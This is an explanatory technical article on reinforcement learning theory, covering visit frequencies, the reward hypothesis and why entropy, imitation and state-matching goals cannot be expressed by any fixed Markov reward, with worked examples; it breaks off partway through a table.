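# Why exploration and distribution-matching goals in reinforcement learning need more than cumulative reward

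## Policies, rewards and visit frequencies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program receives a number, called the reward, after each action and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward in total. Developers have used this method to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models.

Researchers usually tell a reinforcement learning program what to do by assigning a fixed number, called a reward, to each action in each situation. Many accept some version of the reward hypothesis, the claim that maximising expected total reward can express any goal. This approach works well for a goal like reaching an exit quickly. Other goals concern the overall pattern of behaviour. A robot might need to visit all parts of a building about equally often, a driving program to have the same habits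 as an expert driver, or a text generator to produce several kinds of answer in set proportions. For the robot, how useful it is to visit a corridor depends on how often it goes everywhere else. Researchers state such goals using information theory, chiefly entropy, KL divergence and mutual information. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, proved that some of these goals have no equivalent fixed reward. The argument depends on how often a policy visits each situation, so the definitions come first.

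### The Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook, Sutton and Barto define the agent as the learner and decision maker, and the environment as everything outside it. At each time step the environment is in some state, such as a robot's position or the text a language model has written so far. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward.

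*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) defines an MDP by its possible states and actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the probabilities of the starting states, the reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. If earlier events also affect what happens next, the modeller has to include that history in the state.

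A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest useful form assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in each state s, and these probabilities stay the same at every time step. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action in each state. A history-dependent policy is more general because its choice can also depend on what has already happened.

Following a policy produces a sequence of states and actions, a trajectory. In some tasks the sequence comes to a natural end, as a game of chess does, and one run from start to finish is an episode. In others it goes on indefinitely. The return is the total reward along the trajectory, with later rewards counting for less:

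G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Discounting keeps this sum finite when the task never ends. With a reward of 1 at every step, the return is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. In tasks that end, γ can be 1 (no discounting). Both the policy and the environment can involve chance, so the return can vary from run to run. The standard objective is therefore the average return, called the expected return.

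From here on, a *fixed reward* means a number for each state-action pair that does not change with time, the history of the episode or the policy being trained.

### Counting visits

Expected return summarises a policy in one number. The occupancy measure keeps more: for each state-action pair, it gives the share of time that the policy spends there. *Visit frequencies* is a plainer name for the same thing. The discounted form is

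d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), with t = 0, 1, 2, …

where P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) is the probability that at step t the agent is in state s and takes action a. The weights (1 − γ)γᵗ add up to 1, so the frequencies do too. One way to picture them is to imagine stopping the process after each step with probability 1 − γ, and to ask where it stops. The average form drops the discount and takes the long-run share of time steps, that is, the limit of the average of P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) over the first T steps as T grows.

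Discounted and average visit frequencies can differ considerably. If a robot leaves its dock at the first step and never returns, then with γ = 0.9 the dock has a discounted frequency of 0.1, and all other locations share the remaining 0.9. The dock's average frequency is zero, because the robot spends only one of infinitely many steps there.

Papers define visit frequencies differently. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, and Karwowski and colleagues leave out the factor 1 − γ, so their frequencies add up to 1/(1 − γ). For episodes of a fixed length, *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses a separate table for each step, which holds the probability of each state-action pair at that step. Adding the tables together gives the expected number of visits to each pair per episode. For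 a given reward, horizon and discount, these choices don't affect which policy is best.

### Expected reward is a weighted sum of visits

Visit frequencies matter here because expected cumulative reward depends on the policy only through them. The derivation takes three steps. Start from the expected return, multiplied by 1 − γ so that the scale matches:

(1 − γ) E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

The expected reward at step t is the reward of each pair times the probability of being at that pair, so this equals

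(1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) r(s, a)

Now change the order of the sums, which is legitimate because the discounted series converges absolutely:

Σₛ,ₐ r(s, a) × [(1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)]

The bracket is the definition of d(s, a). Hence

expected reward = Σₛ,ₐ r(s, a) d(s, a)

Zahavy and colleagues prove the same identity with the long-run average in place of the discounted sum. The multiplier 1 − γ is the same for every policy, so it does not change their ranking.

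The last step moves r(s, a) outside the sum over time, which is possible only because r(s, a) does not depend on t. The reward must also not depend on the policy, or the weights in the resulting sum would not be constant. A *linear goal* is a sum of visit frequencies multiplied by constant weights, and maximising expected cumulative reward is always a linear goal. A *distribution-level goal* is a nonlinear function of the distribution of states, outputs or returns that a policy produces.

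As Wu and colleagues point out, the same expected reward is a nonlinear function of the policy. Suppose an agent faces two doors in a row, goes through the first with probability p and the second with probability q, and finds a reward of 1 behind the second. If it declines either door, the episode ends. Its expected reward is pq, a product of two policy probabilities. But pq is also the expected number of visits to the room behind the second door, so the expected reward is 1 × that number. Changing variables from action probabilities to visit frequencies therefore makes the expected reward linear.

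### The polytope of visit frequencies

An agent cannot choose its visit frequencies freely. It can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from somewhere, and this gives one equation for each state s:

Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) ρ(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′)

Here ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s. The left side is the share of time spent in s, and the right side adds the share from starting there to the share from arriving there. For the robot that leaves its dock, the equation is 0.1 = 0.1 × 1 + 0 for the dock and 0.9 = 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9) for everywhere else. In the average form, the starting term disappears, γ becomes 1, and we add the requirement that the frequencies sum to 1.

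These equations, together with the condition that no frequency is negative, describe exactly the visit frequencies that some policy can achieve. Because there are finitely many conditions, all linear, and the set they define is bounded, that set is a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape like a polygon or a cube but usually in many more dimensions. "Convex" means that every point on the straight line between two achievable points is also achievable. In an episodic task, this is true because a mixture policy, which draws one of several stored policies at random at the start of each episode, has visit frequencies equal to the weighted average of theirs.

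The corners of the polytope are the visit frequencies of deterministic policies. Wu and colleagues give a short proof for the discounted case. They first show that every deterministic policy gives a corner. Suppose its frequencies were a weighted average of two other achievable sets of frequencies. The policy has frequency zero for every action it never takes, and frequencies cannot be negative, so both sets must also have zero for those actions. Both sets therefore come from policies that choose the same action as the deterministic policy in every state it visits. This makes their frequencies identical to its own, which contradicts the assumption that they were different. Conversely, every corner is the only best point for some reward function. Since every reward function has at least one deterministic policy among its best policies, the corner must come from a deterministic policy.

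With |S| states and |A| actions, the polytope has at most |A| to the power |S| corners, or about a million for ten states and four actions. Karwowski and colleagues give its dimension as at most |S|(|A| − 1), which is less than the number of state-action pairs because the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1. With two states and two actions, for example, there are four frequencies, but the achievable combinations lie in a two-dimensional plane.

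Finding the best policy for a fixed reward is then a linear programme that maximises a weighted sum over a polytope. A weighted sum always reaches its maximum at some corner, though other points may tie. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (Yang, 2026) gives a small example from a related planning problem with two criteria. The achievable totals span a rectangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), and one plan scores (1, 2), halfway along the top edge. That plan ties with the two top corners if the first criterion has zero weight and the second a positive one, but no choice of weights makes it the only optimum.

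The proofs above assume finitely many states and actions. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, establish the polytope and its deterministic corners for the average form. They also assume that, under each stationary policy, the agent ends up circulating in the same set of states wherever it starts. Without this assumption, long-run visit frequencies can depend on the starting state. In undiscounted tasks with an absorbing end state, a policy might never reach the end and so make infinitely many visits to other states. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*, show that the corners among the finite occupancy measures still come from deterministic policies.

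### From visit frequencies back to a policy

Since the share of time spent taking action a in state s is the share of time in s multiplied by the probability of choosing a there, one division recovers the policy:

π(a|s) = d(s, a) / Σₐ′ d(s, a′)

If a state's two actions have visit frequencies of 0.06 and 0.18, the policy picks the first with probability 0.06/0.24 = 1/4 and the second with probability 3/4. In a state the policy never visits, the formula would divide by zero, and the policy can use any action probabilities there. Several policies can therefore share one occupancy measure, but they differ only in states they never visit. For fixed-length episodes, the same division applies separately at each step, and the resulting policy may change from step to step.

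In the average-form setting of Luo and Pappas, a stationary policy, which uses no memory, can match the long-run visit frequencies of any history-dependent policy. The two policies may still behave quite differently within a run.

Some care is necessary with blends, because averaging the frequencies of two policies is not the same as averaging their action probabilities. Suppose two deterministic policies differ in a single state, where the first spends 60% of its time and the second 20%. To land halfway between their frequencies, a stationary policy must follow the first one's choice in that state with probability

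(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

by a formula that Luo and Pappas derive. The second policy's choice sends the agent away for three times as long on average before it returns, so it needs only a third as many turns to fill the same amount of time.

### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Visit frequencies add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution. Information theory has standard measures of how evenly spread a distribution is and how close it is to another. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) defines these measures in the form that researchers use for agents. All values here use natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat; one bit is about 0.693 nats.

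Entropy measures evenness:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain. It is greatest when all outcomes are equally likely, where it equals the logarithm of the number of outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2 = 0.693 nats, while a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325 nats.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far a distribution p lies from a distribution q:

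KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)]

The Kullback-Leibler divergence from a distribution p to a distribution q is zero only when the two are equal. From a biased coin with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 to a fair coin, it is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368 nats. In the other direction it is 0.511 nats, so people call it a directed measure rather than a distance. If an outcome has positive probability under p but zero probability under q, the divergence is infinite.

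Mutual information involves two variables, and measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

The second term is the average entropy left in Y once one knows Z. Suppose a sensor reports the result of a hidden fair coin toss and is correct 90% of the time, whichever way the coin fell. Before the report, the uncertainty is 0.693 nats. Afterwards, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.325 nats, so the report provides 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. This matches the KL figure because mutual information is the average KL divergence from beliefs after the report to beliefs before it. A perfect sensor would provide the full 0.693 nats, and one that reported at random would provide none.

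Mutual information depends heavily on which two variables are chosen. Belikov gives the example of an agent that always turns left in one place and right in another. The mutual information between its action and its current state is high, since each can be inferred from the other. But once the current state is known, the action never varies, so it gives no further information about what comes next.

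### The two-room example

A very small MDP illustrates most of what follows. An agent starts in a state with three actions. Actions a1 and a2 both lead to room X, action a3 leads to room Y, and the episode ends on arrival. The environment is deterministic, and rewards are not discounted.

Every episode passes through the start state exactly once under any policy, so the only state visit frequencies a policy can change are the shares of episodes that end in room X and in room Y. The reward depends only on the room, so actions a1 and a2 both earn the reward of room X, and a3 earns the reward of room Y.

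If the agent picks among its actions uniformly at random, each has probability 1/3. Two of the three lead to X, so the visit frequencies are 2/3 for X and 1/3 for Y: choosing evenly among actions does not mean visiting the rooms evenly. Now let room X be worth 1 and room Y be worth 4. The linear identity gives an expected reward of

(2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 4 = 2

and averaging over the three actions directly, (1 + 1 + 4)/3, gives the same.

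## Why reward on state-action pairs is the standard way to state a goal

There are two reasons to state a goal as a fixed reward. The first is the reward hypothesis, which is a claim about what goals are. The second is practical, because a fixed reward lets a program break a long task into single steps, restrict its search to simple policies, and learn from a sample of its own attempts. The practical reason would hold even if the reward hypothesis were false.

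### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, stated the reward hypothesis in 2004, which is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a number the agent receives. This statement is too loose to prove or refute because it doesn't define a goal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) defined the terms and worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds.

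They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. Since chance affects what happens, the preferences must also cover probability distributions over histories. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some time step onwards, the distribution of histories it produces is always at least as good. The reward can depend only on the latest observation and action, which makes it a *Markov reward*. When the agent can observe the whole state, this is a fixed reward on state-action pairs. However, the discount factor can vary between steps, so the form they allow is slightly more general than the standard one.

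Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward can represent a set of preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four come from the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s:

- Completeness. Any two outcomes are comparable. Someone may prefer an apple to a banana, prefer the banana or like them equally, but must have some answer.
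- Transitivity. Someone who likes an apple at least as much as a banana, and a banana at least as much as chocolate, likes an apple at least as much as chocolate.
- Independence. Suppose one coin pays an apple on heads and another, with the same bias, pays a banana on heads. Both pay chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers apples to bananas must prefer the first coin, whatever the bias.
- Continuity. If a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, then for some bias, a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails is exactly as good as the banana.

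These four axioms guarantee that every history can be assigned a utility so that preferred gambles have higher expected utility. One could then define the reward for each step as the utility it adds to the history so far. But that reward may depend on everything that happened earlier, so it need not be Markov.

The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes the dependence on the past. It requires that putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their values by a factor γ specific to that step. Suppose one history is worth 10 and another 4, and the agent must first wait a minute, with a reward of −1 and γ = 0.9. The histories are now worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 and −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6, so the gap shrinks from 6 to 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The wait can narrow the gap but can't reverse it. A diner who wants white wine after ordering fish and red wine after ordering steak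 breaks this axiom, because the choice of food reverses the preference between the wines.

Each axiom rules out some goals that people seem to have. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object to completeness because some values may have no common measure. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who points out that a stick cannot simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect such as length or mass. The same may be true of happiness and justice. Being unable to rank two options is different from being indifferent between them. If two options were exactly equal, a small improvement to one would make it the better choice, but such an improvement often doesn't settle a choice between justice and mercy. This is a serious objection to the hypothesis as an account of everything people mean by goals. It has less force against using rewards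 in practice, because an agent has to do something in every situation, and a designer who writes down a reward has compared the options, intentionally or not.

Independence is also controversial. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The two choices differ only in the result that both options share in 89% of cases, which is $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to prefer the 11% chance of $1 million too.

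Bowling and colleagues show that constraints cause a similar reversal. Suppose a designer wants the highest average speed, provided the average safety margin is not negative. Plan A has speed 5 and margin 0, plan B has speed 10 and margin −2, and plan C has speed 1 and margin 4. The designer prefers A to B because B breaks the constraint. If a fair coin decides between A and C, the average speed is 3 and the average margin is 2. If it decides between B and C, the average speed is 5.5 and the average margin is 1. Both mixtures satisfy the constraint, so the designer now prefers the one with B because it is faster.

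### What a fixed reward makes easy to compute

The return from any point in an episode is the reward for the present step plus γ times the return from the next state onwards:

G = r₀ + γ(r₁ + γr₂ + …)

Let q*(s, a) be the highest expected return available to an agent that has just taken action a in state s. Taking averages in the line above gives

q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ q*(s′, a′)

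This is the Bellman equation. It splits a long problem into single steps, so we can judge an action by its immediate reward and how good each possible next state is. For example, in a corridor of three cells with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for stepping out of the last cell, the best values are 1 in the last cell, 0.9 in the middle one and 0.81 in the first. The split works only because the environment is Markov and the reward is fixed.

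Dynamic programming solves the equation by starting with any guesses for q*, computing the right-hand side from them, and repeating with the results as the new guesses. Averaging over next states and taking a maximum cannot increase the largest error, and multiplying by γ shrinks it. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the largest error to less than 1% of its original size. With ten states and four actions, each round updates 40 numbers, whereas checking every deterministic policy would mean evaluating about a million. If the agent does not know the transition probabilities, it can use Q-learning, which moves its estimate of q*(s, a) a little towards the reward it just received plus γ times its highest estimate for any action in the state it reached.

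The Bellman equation also shows why at least one best policy is deterministic and needs no memory. Since q*(s, a) depends only on s and a, how the agent reached s can't affect which action is best there. Randomising can't help either, because it earns an average of the q* values, which can't exceed the largest of them. In the two-room example, always taking a3 earns 4, while choosing uniformly earns only 2. A learner can therefore ignore every policy that randomises or uses memory. This saves a lot of work, but it doesn't help a designer who wants the agent to visit both rooms.

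The third benefit is that an agent can learn from sampled episodes. Each episode's return can be computed from that episode alone, and expected return is the average of these returns. A single episode's return is therefore an unbiased estimate of expected return, which means it may be far off but is right on average. Under the uniform policy in the two-room example, each episode returns 1 or 4, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Over 100 episodes, the standard error falls to 0.14.

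The same is true of the direction in which to adjust the policy. Write p(τ) for the probability of trajectory τ and ∇ for the derivative with respect to the policy's parameters. Since ∇p = p ∇ln p,

∇ Σ p(τ) G(τ) = Σ p(τ) G(τ) ∇ln p(τ)

The right-hand side is again an average over episodes, so the agent can estimate it by sampling. The agent doesn't need to know the environment's probabilities, because they don't depend on the policy's parameters and so drop out of ∇ln p(τ), leaving the sum of ∇ln π(a|s) over the steps of the episode. The derivation assumes that G(τ), the score of a given trajectory, doesn't change with the policy. If it did, the gradient would have a second term, which the standard estimate would leave out.

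### Sets of policies that no fixed reward can pick out

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested the reward hypothesis in another way. They let a designer name a set of acceptable deterministic policies, then looked for a fixed reward under which every policy in the set scores higher than every deterministic policy outside the set.

One of their examples has two states and two actions. In the simplest version, the agent passes through the first state, then the second, and the episode ends. The designer wants it to take a different action in each state, in either order. Let u₁ and u₂ be the rewards for the two actions in the first state, and v₁ and v₂ the rewards in the second. Without discounting, the four policies score as follows.

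| Action in first state | Action in second state | Acceptable? | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | yes | u₁ + v₂ |
| 2 | 1 | yes | u₂ + v₁ |
| 1 | 1 | no | u₁ + v₁ |
| 2 | 2 | no | u₂ + v₂ |

The two acceptable policies have a combined score of u₁ + u₂ + v₁ + v₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones. Discounting multiplies v₁ and v₂ by γ, but the two totals remain equal. Bowling and colleagues note that this goal violates temporal γ-indifference in the same way as the diner's choice of wine.

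In a DeepMind article with the same title, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) give a more natural case, in which a robot should go all the way round a block in either direction. A reward that makes both circuits optimal must make both directions optimal in every cell on the route. By the Bellman equation, shuttling back and forth between two cells is then optimal too.

A designer might settle for a looser standard, under which acceptable policies can have different scores as long as they all score higher than the rest. Suppose that in the two-state example only the policy that takes action 2 twice is unacceptable. No reward can give the other three policies equal scores above the bad policy's, but a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 gives them 2, 1 and 1, and gives the bad policy 0. For the original pair of policies, no reward meets either standard.

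Abel and colleagues also give an efficient way to tell whether a suitable reward exists. Each policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of its visit frequencies, so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. A linear programme either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist. They ran this test on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, drawing 200 sets for each configuration. In nearly every configuration, some sets had no suitable reward, and this became more common as the acceptable policies differed more.

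They prove only that, for some combinations of environment and task, no Markov reward works. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates this as a claim about every finite environment, which is too strong. In an environment with one state and two actions, for example, a reward can favour either action or make them equal, and that covers every possible set of acceptable policies. Some of the failures are also uninteresting. No reward can separate two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches, but it is hard to see why a designer would need to.

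### Ranking policies instead of naming the best

These results depend heavily on what counts as expressing a goal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that any single deterministic policy is optimal under some fixed reward, such as one that gives 1 for the action the policy takes in each state and 0 for every other action. They therefore set a harder test, in which the reward must rank all policies, including randomised ones, in the same order as the goal does. They argue that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward needs to correctly rank the imperfect policies that training does find.

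Under this test, they prove that a fixed reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. This rules out, for example, a goal that judges a policy by the lower of its scores on two objectives. If one policy scores 10 and 0 and another scores 0 and 10, choosing between them with a fair coin scores 5 and 5 on average, which is better than either policy under this goal. A weighted sum gives the mixture the average of the two policies' totals, which can't be higher than both.

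Reward also fails to capture a goal that puts safety strictly before speed, but less badly. However large the weight on safety, two randomised policies can differ in safety by so little that speed outweighs the difference, so no weight reproduces the whole ranking of policies. A large enough weight still makes the right policy win, because there are finitely many deterministic policies. When a paper reports that a goal is inexpressible, it therefore matters whether the reward had to reproduce the whole ranking or only pick out the best policy.

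Skalse and Abate also study modal tasks, their term for tasks about what the agent *could* do. Their example is an instruction to always be able to return to the start. In any one known environment, a designer can work out which states have no way back and penalise entering them. But if a door locks behind the agent in one building and stays open in another, stepping through it should be penalised only in the first, so no single reward covers both. They think designing a separate reward for each building defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to cope with environments that the designer does not know in advance. That argument is convincing for a robot sent into unfamiliar buildings, but much weaker for a simulator whose rules the designer wrote.

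In their workshop paper *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate present multi-objective, risk-averse and modal tasks as a disproof of Sutton's claim. Bowling and colleagues list the conditions under which the claim is true, without calling it false. The two papers differ mainly on what to conclude when a goal violates an axiom. One can decide either that the reward hypothesis is false or that the goal was not rational. The second option seems hard to defend for the worst-case and safety-first goals above, since engineers routinely state such requirements and can explain why.

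*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) gives the most systematic comparison. It takes 17 ways of stating a goal and proves, for each of the 289 ordered pairs, whether the first can produce every ranking of policies that the second can. It compares rankings rather than optimal policies for the same reason as Skalse and Abate. It considers only policies without memory because common algorithms such as Q-learning produce only those.

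Their results do not form a ladder with fixed rewards at the bottom. Five of the formalisms can each express something that the other four cannot:

- long-run average reward
- a nonlinear function of the expected return
- a reward with an added term for the action probabilities in each state
- linear temporal logic
- reward machines

Average reward ignores anything that happens only early on, whereas discounted reward counts it. The most expressive formalisms in the comparison by Subramani and colleagues are very general, such as arbitrary functions of the policy. Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise these in general, but they did not study how hard each formalism is to optimise.

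Abel and Ho examine that trade-off in a table of about a dozen goal languages, comparing what each can express with how easy it makes computation. Fixed rewards make computation easier because dynamic programming works with them. Abel and Ho suggest that researchers may have chosen the usual rules for adding up rewards largely to keep this computation simple. They rate safety-first rankings as more expressive than Markov reward but unsuited to dynamic programming, and list the computational side of "good enough" goals as unknown. The table is a rough guide, however, because they rate average reward as more expressive than Markov reward, while by Subramani and colleagues' test each can express rankings that the other cannot.

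### Goals that memory can repair and goals that it cannot

In the two-state example, the right action in the second state depends on what the agent did in the first. If the state also records the first action, a fixed reward is enough. It gives 1 in the second state for an action that differs from the recorded one, and 0 otherwise. In general, a designer can handle a goal that depends on the past by adding the relevant part of the past to the state.

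A reward machine does this systematically. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a small set of memory states with rules for moving between them when certain events occur. In the paper's running example, a robot should bring coffee to an office without stepping on the decorations on the floor. The machine starts in a "no coffee yet" state and moves to a "has coffee" state when the robot picks up a cup. Reaching the office in that state earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. Stepping on a decoration at any time ends the task with no reward.

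If the state is only the robot's position, entering the office has no fixed reward, because the reward depends on whether the robot has the coffee. Adding the machine's memory state to the position makes the reward fixed. The larger problem then has a deterministic best policy, and the Bellman equation and ordinary Q-learning apply to it. The table also grows, since 100 positions and two memory states make 200 combined states.

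Linear temporal logic is another way to write such goals. Its formulas combine statements about single steps using operators such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until", and a policy's score is the probability that the formula is true. The coffee task is easy to write in this form, and Toro Icarte and colleagues note that reward machines can handle many of the properties that people express in temporal logic.

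Reward machines and temporal logic are not equivalent. Under the formula "eventually leave the room", an agent that leaves with probability 0.001 at each step scores 1, because it is certain to leave in the end, while an agent that never leaves scores 0. A tiny change in the policy can therefore move the score from 0 to 1. A reward machine with discounting can't reproduce this jump, because its scores change smoothly with the policy. Temporal logic also has a limit that ordinary rewards don't. Each run makes a formula either true or false, so deterministic policies in a deterministic environment can only score 0 or 1, and no formula can strictly rank three of them.

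Reward machines have finitely many memory states, so they can't keep an unlimited count, such as how often the agent has ever visited a place. They also output exact numbers, but *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends them to noisy rewards, using the example of a mine where the ore's purity and market price vary.

Other goals depend on the policy's own distribution of behaviour, and no memory of the episode repairs those. Take the two-room example again, and suppose the goal is to end in room X in at least half of all episodes, with no credit for exceeding half. Let x be the share of episodes that end in X. If an episode ending in X scores f(X) and one ending in Y scores f(Y), the average score is

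x f(X) + (1 − x) f(Y)

x = 0.6 and x = 0.8 are equally good under this goal, so f(X) must equal f(Y). But then x = 0.2 gets the same score, even though it misses the target. Subramani and colleagues prove more generally that some threshold goals match no function of the trajectory, however complicated. A reward machine computes a function of the trajectory, so it can't express these goals either. A complete record of one episode shows which room the agent reached, but the goal depends on how often the agent reaches that room across episodes.

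Estimating the score from one sampled episode at a time also introduces bias. The uniform policy ends in X two-thirds of the time, so it meets the target and its true score is 1. But if each episode is scored separately, the target counts as met in only two-thirds of episodes, and the average score is 0.67.

We can tell the two groups apart by asking whether scoring each episode separately, with a full record of it, and then averaging the scores would rank policies correctly. If so, enough memory will in principle turn the goal into a fixed reward. A robot that has to divide its time evenly between rooms within every shift has a goal of this kind, since a larger state can hold the counts so far. If the visits only have to even out over many shifts, the goal fails the test because it is a function of the visit frequencies, like the convex goals for which Zahavy and colleagues proved that no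 equivalent fixed reward exists.

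## Why entropy and matching goals have no equivalent fixed reward

Designers can write exploration, imitation and safety goals as functions of the visit frequencies d(s, a). Most of these functions are nonlinear, so no choice of constant weights turns them into an expected reward. To find out whether a fixed reward could still lead to the same behaviour, we need to compare the optimal policies for each goal.

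### The goals and their formulas

Let d(s) = Σₐ d(s, a) be the share of time spent in state s, whatever the action. Let d_E be an expert's visit frequencies, and q a target distribution over states that the designer chooses. The table lists goals from Zahavy and colleagues, *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022), and *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026).

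| Goal | Formula | Linear? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward | maximise Σ r(s, a) d(s, a) | yes |
| Pure exploration | maximise −Σ d(s) ln d(s) | no |
| Imitation, squared distance | minimise Σ (d(s, a) − d_E(s, a))² | no |
| Imitation, KL divergence | minimise Σ d(s, a) ln [d(s, a)/d_E(s, a)] | no |
| State-marginal matching | minimise Σ d(s) ln [d(s)/q(s)] | no |
| Safety limit | maximise Σ r(s, a) d(s, a), subject to Σ c(s, a) d(s, a) ≤ C | yes, with a linear limit |
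| Penalty for crowding | maximise Σ r(s, a) d(s, a) − λ Σ max(d(s) − u(s), 0)² | no |

In the safety limit, c(s, a) is a cost, such as 1 for each step in a hazardous area, and C is the highest average cost the designer accepts. The crowding penalty applies when the agent spends more than a share u(s) of its time in state s, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

The value of a linear function halfway between two sets of visit frequencies is the average of its values at those two sets. Entropy is not linear, as the two-room example shows. Always going to room X gives an entropy of 0, and so does always going to room Y, but splitting visits evenly between them gives 0.693.

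Entropy is concave, so its value at a blend is never below the blend of its values. Squared distance and KL divergence are convex, so their value at a blend is never above the blend of their values. A *convex MDP* is the problem of finding a policy whose occupancy measure minimises a convex function or, equivalently, maximises a concave one. All the goals in the table fit this form, with the safety limit as an added constraint. Goals for discovering distinct skills, which use mutual information, are also nonlinear, but they don't fit this form because they maximise a convex function.

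Exploration and matching are closely related. Expanding the logarithm gives

KL(d‖q) = −H(d) − Σ d(s) ln q(s)

The last sum is linear in d, so on its own it would be equivalent to a fixed reward of ln q(s) for visiting s. Only the entropy term is nonlinear. If the target is uniform over n states, the divergence is ln n − H(d), so maximising entropy is the same as matching a uniform target.

The entropy term can't be dropped. Suppose the target is to end in room X in a quarter of episodes and in room Y in the rest. Without the entropy term, the fixed rewards would be ln(1/4) = −1.386 for X and ln(3/4) = −0.288 for Y, so an agent maximising them would always go to Y.

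Mutti and colleagues also list a risk-averse goal, the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes, known as conditional value at risk. This depends on how returns vary between episodes, which visit frequencies don't determine. Suppose an agent makes two moves, each with a reward of 0 or 1. If it tosses a fair coin before each move, it earns 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If it tosses once and repeats the choice, it earns 0 or 2 with equal probability. The visit frequencies are identical, but the worst half of episodes averages 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second.

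### Lemma 1 and its proof

Zahavy and colleagues prove (Lemma 1) that, for some MDP and some convex goal, no fixed reward has exactly the same set of best visit frequencies as the goal. Every fixed reward has at least one best policy that is deterministic, because a weighted sum over a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner. But some goals have no best policy that is deterministic, so their set of best visit frequencies can't equal that of any fixed reward.

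The two-room example supplies such a goal. Let y be the share of episodes that end in room Y, and let the goal be to maximise the entropy of the final room:

H = −y ln y − (1 − y) ln(1 − y)

H has the same value at y and 1 − y. It is also strictly concave, so for any y other than 1/2, H is higher at their midpoint, 1/2, than at either of them. Its only maximum is therefore at 1/2. Lin and colleagues use this argument for an agent that makes a single choice between two actions, and conclude that the only best policy picks each with probability 1/2.

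With rewards r_X and r_Y for the two rooms, the expected reward is

r_X + (r_Y − r_X) y

This is a straight line in y, so the best policy always goes to X or always goes to Y, depending on whether r_X or r_Y is larger. If the rewards are equal, the line is flat and every policy is best.

| Share of episodes ending in Y | Reward if X = 1, Y = 4 | Reward if X = 1, Y = 1 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
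| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
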